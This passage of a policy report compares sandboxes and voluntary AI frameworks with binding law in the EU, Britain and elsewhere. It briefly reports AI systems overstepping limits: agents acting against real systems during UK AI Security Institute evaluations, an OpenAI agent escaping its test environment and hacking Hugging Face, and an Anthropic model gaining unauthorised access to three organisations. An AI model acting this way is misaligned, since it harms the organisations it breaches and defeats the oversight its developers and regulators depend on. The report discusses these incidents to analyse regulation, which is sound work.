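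Britain's full regime for crypto-assets starts on 25 October 2027, 136 months after the sandbox opened. Until then, the FCA's oversight of crypto covers only advertising and money laundering, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes landmark crypto rules*. The FCA began taking applications on 30 September 2026, under regulations made that year. Firms that apply after 28 February 2027 may have to stop business until they have permission, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Crypto Regulation Gets Underway* (2026).

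| | Kenya: mobile money | Britain: crypto-assets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | February 2007 | June 2016 |
| Law adopted | December 2011 | 2026 |
| Detailed rules apply | August 2014 | October 2027 |
| Months from start to detailed rules | 90 | 136 |
| Size of the trial | Grew to a national service | Small tests with limits on customers |

The sandbox probably didn't cause the British delay. The Treasury and Parliament, not the FCA, decide which activities need a licence. The Bank of England also judged in 2018 that crypto-assets were too small to threaten financial stability, which gave ministers a reason to wait unrelated to the tests.

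The tests also didn't prepare much of the eventual regime. They mostly covered payments and ways to record shares or debt. The 2027 rules also deal with trading platforms, insider trading and market manipulation, which a small payments trial can't reveal much about.

The European Commission proposed a crypto-asset law in September 2020, and it applied in full from December 2024, 34 months before Britain's will. The lack of an EU-wide sandbox may not be the reason. The law took effect at the same time in Lithuania, whose central bank had opened a blockchain sandbox in 2020, and in Germany, which had chosen not to have a financial sandbox, because both countries took their rules from the EU regardless of what their own regulators were testing.

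### What the studies measure

The best-known evidence on the British scheme concerns fundraising. Because firms entered the sandbox in successive groups, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) could compare firms that had entered with those still to enter. A later version from the Bank for International Settlements, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entry and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to patent inventions. The researchers attribute the funding gains to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

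This is good evidence that firms gain from supervised testing, which helps explain why they accept the conditions, but it doesn't show when a permanent rule follows.

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) comes closer. It covers 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries and reports that about half of the regulators surveyed had changed a regulation after live tests. That figure comes from a small survey, CGAP and the World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), which went to 62 regulators and received 31 responses. The regulators were also judging their own projects. When asked whether any of their schemes for innovators, including advice desks, had led to regulatory changes, 11 said yes and 13 said no.

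Some individual cases are more persuasive. Dubai's regulator gave an online investment adviser, Sarwa, a restricted licence and wrote rules for that kind of business while the test was running. Malaysia's central bank used tests of remote identity checks to prepare draft requirements, which it published in December 2019. In Kenya, a firm that finishes a test with the capital markets regulator either gets a licence under existing rules or may operate temporarily until new ones are ready.

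The live test may matter less than the discussions between regulators and firms that accompany it. Some policymakers told the World Bank that rule changes came from talking openly with firms and giving them guidance. In Singapore, 75% of sandbox applicants withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox. An advice desk could have helped many of them for much less money than a sandbox.

Neither study measures delay. Doing so would require comparing when similar countries, with and without a sandbox, adopted a rule for the same new product. The World Bank's count also treats both new and relaxed duties as a "change in regulation", so a sandbox that led a regulator to drop a consumer protection would count as a success. Neither study measures customer losses either. The World Bank found no recorded complaints against sandbox firms, but the oldest sandboxes were only about four years old at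 the time.

### Favoured firms and friendly regulators

Critics object that a sandbox gives the firms it admits an advantage over their competitors. The fundraising results strengthen this objection, because a regulator that accepts one start-up and rejects another may be deciding which of them attracts investors. The World Bank lists an uneven playing field among the main risks of sandboxes, and adds that they sometimes prolong uncertainty about the rules.

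A regulator may also become too close to the firms it helps. A case officer who has spent months on a firm's product may not want to support a rule that would force it off the market. The FCA encourages this by counting it as a success that roughly 90% of firms finishing the first round were moving towards a wider launch. Germany's financial supervisors decided against a sandbox partly for this reason. Promoting competition was not a main part of their legal mandate, and they feared that admitting firms would create conflicts of interest.

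Supporters reply that the market was already uneven, because a large bank has a compliance department and a start-up doesn't. The FCA, unlike the German supervisors, has a legal duty to promote competition. It counts large compliance resources against an applicant when deciding who can enter the sandbox, and it sets time limits so that a firm can't keep its advantage indefinitely. In the World Bank's survey, 52% of regulators waived the full licence temporarily but required one at the end.

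This is a fairly good answer on unequal treatment. It is weaker on capture, because the relationship between the firm and the regulator can continue after the test ends, and the same regulator may later advise on the permanent rules. Finding out whether capture happens would require comparing the rules regulators wrote for products they had tested with those they wrote for similar products they hadn't.

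### AI sandboxes in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for its test, but it must still pay for any damage it causes. These sandboxes can't delay the enactment of the Act's duties, because the same law created both. A late sandbox mainly deprives companies of help preparing for those duties.

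The EU has chosen a framework for sandboxes in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a non-binding recommendation that the Commission proposed on 9 September 2026 and sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the common principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

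Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab would relax the law further. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence by the science and technology department (DSIT) that ran from October 2025 to January 2026, proposed an economy-wide sandbox for AI products that existing rules hinder. In the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July, ministers said they would seek powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill to suspend legislation for a test and make the change permanent if the test went well. The powers were still only planned in September, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) promised them again.

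In Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, a commentator called this potentially "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change acts of Parliament without a new act. The commentator hoped it would be, arguing that Parliament is too slow for modern technology. For anyone worried about binding duties, the direction of change matters more than its speed. Firms in the FCA's sandbox had to leave it and obtain a full licence, whereas a successful Growth Lab test could end with a rule being removed for everyone.

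The US SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, has a similar aim. It would let AI companies request two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in all. A ten-year test would be longer than the 90 months M-Pesa spent under letters of no objection. A year after its introduction, the bill had not become law and critics were still campaigning against it. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* argues that it would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

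Utah offers better evidence that an AI sandbox can lead to new duties. Banta (2026) reports in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that the state's Office of AI Policy lets companies test products under customised oversight while it studies where the state may need more regulation. The office opened in July 2024 and studied mental health chatbots first. By May 2025, a state law required these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricted what companies could do with users' data. Ten months is probably too short for the law to have been based on completed tests. It seems to have come mostly from study and discussion, a pattern that also appears in the World Bank's interviews.

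### Risks that a test cannot contain

A financial sandbox works because the regulator can limit who gets hurt. If a money transfer fails, the firm refunds a known customer. Testing an AI tool that reads scans in three hospitals can work the same way, since doctors can check its results and stop using it.

Even for such products, a test can miss rare harms. If a test on *n* people produces no serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. If a chatbot seriously harms none of 5,000 test users, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or 60,000 people among 100 million users.

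AI products also change after the test. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised not to take action over specified fair-lending questions against Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning. By 2019, data supplied by Upstart showed that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower. In 2022 the company asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for the bureau's review.

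The most serious risks from frontier AI fall largely on people outside any test. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to take part in the test, and a refund guarantee or an exit plan won't help it. A company can't recall a model once others have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. Even closed tests can affect systems outside them, as the UK AI Security Institute found when agents acted against real systems during its evaluations. Regulators can still study such models before release, on isolated computers and without real customers, but then they lose the live market that a sandbox exists to provide.

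A frontier developer also has less reason than a financial start-up to enter a sandbox. The start-up accepts limits on the customers it can serve because it can't legally trade without a licence. Where an AI developer can release a model without a licence, a regulator has little to offer it in return for accepting supervision.

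## The European Union: from ethics guidelines to the AI Act and its postponement

The European Union began with voluntary ethics guidelines for AI and then passed the AI Act. By December 2026 companies had to obey only part of it, because in July the EU had postponed the duties that most closely follow the guidelines.

### Dates and lags

In April 2018 the European Commission adopted an AI strategy that included an expert group. The 52-member group began work that June. It published draft guidelines in December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines set out seven voluntary requirements.

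In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office (Larsson, *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*). Within those 100 days, the Commission published a White Paper asking for views on possible rules, but it did not propose the law until 13 months after her deadline.

The AI Act bans a few practices, but most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Each group of duties has its own starting date.

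| Date | Event | Months since the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Expert group presents its guidelines | 0 |
| February 2020 | Commission publishes its White Paper | 10 |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | 24 |
| June 2024 | EU adopts the Act | 62 |
| February 2025 | Bans apply | 70 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 76 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 88 |
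| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring | 104 (originally 88) |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 112 (originally 100) |

The EU enacted the AI Act 62 months after the ethics guidelines. The Act's rules apply in stages, from 70 months after the guidelines for the bans to 112 months for AI in regulated products, if the last date holds.

These are long lags, but the EU is slow even without a voluntary stage. REACH, its chemicals law, took 70 months from White Paper to adoption, and the AI Act took 52. If the guidelines delayed the Act, they most likely did so before the White Paper, which came only 22 months after the 2018 strategy. Part of this period was also a poor time to legislate, because a bill proposed in mid-2018 would have had less than a year before the European elections.

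### Turning seven requirements into articles

Most of the guidelines' content did become law, which makes this a clear case of conversion.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Main articles of the Act | What the law does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Developers must manage risks and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity |
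| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Developers must check the quality of their data; privacy stays mainly with data protection law |
| Transparency | 11–13, 50 | High-risk systems need documentation, logs and instructions; chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 27 | Developers must look for bias in data, and some users must assess effects on fundamental rights |
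| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | 17, 43, 73 | Developers need quality controls and a conformity check, and must report serious incidents |

The largest loss was in scope, since the guidelines addressed every AI system, while most of these articles cover only high-risk ones. A company whose system falls outside that category can still treat human oversight as optional. The guidelines' requirement on society and the environment also remained largely voluntary, although developers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy use.

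The Act added much that the guidelines lacked, including checks before a product goes on sale, a public database of high-risk systems and fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. It also gave people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI, which the guidelines had only recommended.

The Act's preamble lists the seven requirements and credits the expert group, so the link between the Act and the group's guidelines is certain. It is less clear whether the law needed the group. Burri argues in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that the 2021 proposal absorbed ethical norms that had been spreading for years, including British principles for robotics from 2010 and codes written by engineers. Larsson cites a survey that found 84 sets of AI principles by 2019, most of them converging on values such as transparency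 and fairness. The Commission's lawyers could have assembled a similar list from these earlier principles and codes without the expert group.

The group contributed more by having organisations test a checklist based on its seven requirements, starting in June 2019. The Commission reported in its White Paper that existing laws already reflected several of these requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. Drafters could then see where new duties would add something. Supporters of voluntary frameworks expect them to help in this way.

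In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two of the group's ethics experts said some members were nevertheless disappointed that the White Paper had skipped most of the group's detailed proposals.

### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the expert group, feared that the guidelines would help companies hold off legislation. In slides for a European Parliament panel, Metzinger (2019) defined *ethics washing* as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The term had already appeared in the title of a chapter by Wagner (2018), *Ethics as an escape from regulation: From "ethics-washing" to ethics-shopping?* Ethics washing, like the whitewashing that Marchant describes, doesn't always displace a law.

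Metzinger's main evidence was the removal of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining them. After holding workshops, they proposed red lines on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition and AI systems not disclosed as AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. The final text discusses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the group's 52 seats, and only four members were ethicists.

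Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation in the group, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope as the main opponent of red lines. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment. The matching accounts from two critics inside the group are decent evidence that industry diluted the guidelines.

Industry was not behind every deletion, though. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control. Klöver and Fanta write that two other academics in the group threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The final guidelines mention superintelligence only in a footnote.

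The red lines had a better fate in the law than in the guidelines:

- **Scoring citizens:** the Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm.
- **Facial recognition:** police may not use it to identify people in public in real time, but there are exceptions, such as a search for a missing person. Most other remote identification counts as high-risk.
- **AI in disguise:** developers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine.
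- **Autonomous weapons:** the Act exempts military AI altogether.

The Act originally banned eight practices, including some that Metzinger's account does not cover, such as using software to infer employees' emotions. The Commission had included four bans in its first proposal, two years after the guidelines. Even the expert group soon changed its position, recommending a ban on mass scoring in a second report in June 2019. Industry's success in removing the red lines therefore seems to have had little effect on the law.

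In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world. He thought only the incoming Commission could realistically set red lines, which it later did.

Klöver and Fanta describe one direct delay, in November 2018, when the expert group stopped discussing possible laws because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the pause. But the group still delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019, the month the Commission had asked for, so the five-month interruption probably delayed the eventual law little, if at all.

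The reply to the charge of ethics washing is that the guidelines were preparation for a law. FERMA, a European association of risk managers, noted as early as 2019 that the guidelines could shape future legislation. Larsson accepts that companies use self-regulation to argue against laws, but suggests that a fast-moving field may also have needed softer rules until research could support stronger ones.

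In October 2020, fourteen member states urged the Commission to rely on soft law such as self-regulation and voluntary labels. The Commission still proposed a binding law six months later, probably because von der Leyen had publicly committed herself to legislation before companies could show whether the ethics guidelines worked.

### A voluntary code that rests on a binding duty

The argument over self-regulation returned in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, for developers of general-purpose models. The compromise in the final Act was to make the duties binding and explain them in a voluntary code. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the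 most capable ones, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote it with input from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter lists four risks in particular that developers should assess, including loss of control over a model. The expert group had reduced that subject to a footnote in 2019, but six years later it was part of a code backed by a legal duty.

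Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still meet the Act's obligations and show in some other way that it complies.

Signing the code gives a company a known way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis written before the final version, predicted that signatories would also gain a presumption of conformity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms they do not.

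The same amendment eliminated a possible way to make a voluntary code binding. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could give a code "general validity" across the EU. On one reading in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, this would have bound companies that had never signed the code. The Omnibus removed the power as unnecessary.

The original Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was inadequate or not ready by 2 August 2025. This was close to a trigger, except that the Commission was free not to act. Drafters and companies knew that a failed code might lead to rules they had less influence over. The drafters finished the code three weeks before the deadline.

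For the first year after August 2025, nobody could fine a developer for breaking these duties. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. It can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

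The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

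Some of the questions followed serious incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent formal requests to both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The power to make such requests is a practical advantage of a binding duty, since under a purely voluntary code the office could only have asked again.

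However, the duty may not cover models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's duties apply largely to models that companies place on the European market, and a model under test may not be on sale yet.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" overstated the situation, because the enforcement steps reported by early December were requests for information and the high-risk duties did not apply.

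### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Regnier answered that there would be no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed one. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Without it, the first high-risk duties would have applied six days later.

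The EU's official reason for the postponement was that companies and authorities were not ready. The Act sets general requirements for AI systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards to explain what they mean in practice. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A Commission survey had shown that many member states were also late in appointing authorities.

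These problems were real, but the Commission had caused some of them. The Act allowed it to write common specifications if standards were late. It also had to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but it was still issuing drafts in July, according to Paul, Weiss. Companies could also legally comply with the Act without the standards, though they would run more risk of getting it wrong.

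Competitiveness policy also contributed to the proposed delay. The memorandum attached to the European Commission's proposal opens with the Commission's commitment to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in an influential 2024 report that EU rules were holding back technology companies. The missing standards gave the Commission a practical reason for a delay that its wider policy already favoured. It is hard to say whether either reason would have been enough alone for the Commission to propose the delay.

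The Commission's original proposal would have started the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators instead made those two dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but also the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards arrive early.

For some products, the delay will last beyond the new deadline. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before then can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gives companies 12 to 16 more months to launch products that may be largely exempt from the Act's requirements. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

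*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, states that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is nearly right, with one exception. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but the Omnibus requires them only to take measures that support their learning. Legislators also added two bans, on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that creates child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

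Little of this delay can be traced to the 2019 guidelines. The official reasons do not include them, and companies asked for more time and simpler rules, not for a return to voluntary ethics. The guidelines may have contributed indirectly, because their vague principles became broadly worded duties that then needed detailed standards. But the EU has written product laws this way since the 1980s, leaving the technical detail to standards bodies, so the duties would probably have looked much the same without the guidelines. The stalled revision of REACH, which faced similar pressure over competitiveness, is further evidence that binding rules can be delayed without a voluntary framework.

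The parts of the Act with the longest voluntary preparation are taking the longest to apply. The high-risk duties closely follow the guidelines and will apply 104 to 112 months after them. The duties for general-purpose models, which the expert group never considered, applied 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The guidelines did not necessarily cause the longer wait, because the high-risk duties cover thousands of companies and depend on authorities in 27 countries, while the general-purpose duties cover far fewer developers and have a single enforcer in Brussels.

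## The United Kingdom: voluntary access to models and a law that has not come

In August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent leading AI developers formal requests for information about their security, backed by the threat of a fine. British officials could only ask the companies to provide such information voluntarily. In 2024, the British government had promised binding rules for these companies, but in December 2026 a cabinet minister argued against mandatory testing because the companies might respond by keeping their models out of Britain.

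### From the White Paper to a lapsed promise

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a White Paper with five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and communications, would apply the principles in their own fields, but no law would require them to. Ministers expected to legislate later, when Parliament had time, to make regulators take the principles into account. They also said they might not introduce this duty if the voluntary stage worked well enough.

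The government was therefore announcing in advance that the framework's success would be a reason not to legislate. The planned duty was modest anyway, because it would have bound regulators without changing companies' own obligations.

That duty has not become law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published 42 months after the White Paper, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that use their systems.

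Labour's plan for frontier AI was more ambitious. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which lists a government's planned laws, repeated the promise in vaguer terms and named no bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's testing institute more independence from ministers.

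In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration. By that summer ministers were talking about a broader bill at least a year away. The plans for compulsory pre-release testing lapsed in 2026, the year Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

Members of Parliament kept asking about the promised law. After OpenAI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour Party conference that month, he said he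 would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

| Date | Event | Months since the White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | White Paper sets out five principles | 0 |
| November 2023 | Government founds its AI testing institute | 8 |
| July 2024 | King's Speech promises a law on the most powerful models | 16 |
| October 2026 | Ministers add an AI clause to a cybersecurity bill | 43 |
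| December 2026 | Business secretary rejects a testing law | 45 |

The UK's 45 months without an AI law isn't unusual by itself, since the EU took 62 months to get from its ethics guidelines to the AI Act. But the EU had a proposal before its parliament after 24 months, while the British government had still not produced a bill after 45.

### How the institute gets its models

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute around the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so each developer decides what to hand over, when, and whether testers get a version with safeguards switched off. The safety commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 don't change this.

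In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute access to their models before release. By November the institute and its American counterpart had tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release. The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. Companies benefit from giving it access because its testers find weaknesses that the companies can fix before launch.

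In autumn 2026 the White House decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision, according to newspaper reports relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the developers and the American government "to retain access". The institute was by then testing models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's access therefore depends on company executives and American officials, neither of whom is legally obliged to provide it.

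Narayan said in the same statement that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own models. The institute gives the government an independent opinion, but only about models that developers choose to provide.

### The minister's argument and the reply

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a testing law in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. He said that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, which he saw as a limit on what British law could do, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing such a law. If Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", he said, it would have rules but nobody to regulate. *UK business secretary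 rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) adds that, according to The Guardian, officials also feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

These are separate losses. In the first, British companies and public services can't use a new model. That could hinder work like the two government pilots that, according to Narayan's October statement, used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. In the second, the model goes on sale in Britain as usual, but the institute doesn't see it beforehand.

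An example with invented numbers shows how the fear of losing access can stop a law. Suppose guaranteed access for the institute is worth 10 to the government, and the present voluntary access is worth 7 because a company can refuse or stall. If Parliament passes a law, there is a probability *q* that the companies stop cooperating and the institute gets nothing. The law is then worth 10(1 − *q*), which is more than 7 only if *q* is below 0.3. If voluntary cooperation improves until it is worth 9, the law is worth passing only if *q* is below 0.1. If voluntary access is still worth 7 but the companies would also withdraw their products, a further loss of 5, *q* must be below 0.2.

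When the voluntary arrangement works better, a smaller risk of losing it is enough to rule out a law. Companies can therefore prevent a law by giving officials something valuable that the companies can later withdraw, whereas in economic models of self-regulation they do so by giving the public most of what the law would have provided.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law would apply to the sale, wherever the company trained the model. The EU's AI Act works this way, and American developers still sell in Europe. They would also lose revenue by leaving Britain, so a threat to leave is less credible than a threat to withhold an early copy of a model from the institute.

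Smith (2026), a critic of regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The research found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith takes the British figure as a sign that regulation already slows access. But the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, even though it has a much larger body of technology law. This suggests that a testing law would delay some models but not drive companies out of Britain.

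The comparison is limited because the EU has more than six times Britain's population, which gives companies more reason to tolerate its rules, and because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Byrne's approach also works poorly for models that anyone can download, and it would not by itself cover accidents that happen while a company is still testing a model.

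The October dispute weakens Reynolds's argument in one respect, because Britain nearly lost its access even though it had no testing law. But the dispute also showed that the American government is willing to use access as leverage, and a British statute would not have helped much if Washington had ordered American companies not to comply.

Reynolds's statement is still the most direct evidence in the cases so far that a voluntary arrangement delayed a law. When the American FTC advised Congress against a privacy law in 1999, it said that companies were making progress. Reynolds gave a different reason, the possible loss of the models, which would apply even if the companies were behaving badly. His party had also promised the law, so he is probably not describing a bill that nobody wanted.

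### Ten gaps and four principles

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had called for binding rules less than three weeks earlier. It opened its inquiry in October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then from representatives of four large AI companies, and then from the institute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published on 18 November as HC 689, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

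The committee says that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Cooperation can partly fill other gaps if companies keep their word.

| Gap | What voluntary cooperation can do |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Ministers can publish thresholds, but companies may use their own |
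| Statutory access to models | Nothing if a company refuses |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The institute can check what a company lets it see |
| Controls on training and internal use | Companies can promise controls that nobody can enforce |
| Safety evidence before release | Companies can provide it, and can release a model without it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Companies can report, but may leave out the worst cases |
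| Power to restrict or halt a release | Nothing if a company disagrees |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | One company that refuses can publish a dangerous model for good |
| Liability and redress | Very little, because victims need a right they can use in court |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Companies can promise not to retaliate, but staff need a remedy if they do |

The committee sets out five approaches to filling the gaps, all of which may be necessary. Ministers could make targeted laws against known risks, give people digital rights, make it a crime to misuse models for harm, and seek an international convention. They could also impose a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would suit a fast-moving technology better than a fixed list of tests, because a developer could not defend itself by passing a test that no longer measured the danger. Someone would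 also have to enforce the duty. The institute is not a regulator, and companies might be less open with it if it became one. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving enforcement to a separate body and leaving the testing to the institute.

The committee also acknowledges Reynolds's main premise. It says that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that models with downloadable weights are hard to control once released.

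Burnham answered on 30 November by calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A transcript of the debate (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026) records his four principles: control at every level, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He planned to take them to the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. He also quoted a letter in which the institute said it believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

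Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. But the committee wanted a legal duty to report incidents, and Burnham was only starting what he called a conversation about global guardrails. Britain had a second set of AI principles 44 months after its first, and both were still voluntary. The new set might become a treaty, as the voluntary rules on hazardous exports did, but that treaty was adopted more than nine years after the first voluntary procedure.

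### A clause in the cyber bill

Binding powers may come by another route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. It would make regulated organisations report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government said on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would consider adding protections against AI that escapes human control, and might include near-miss reporting.

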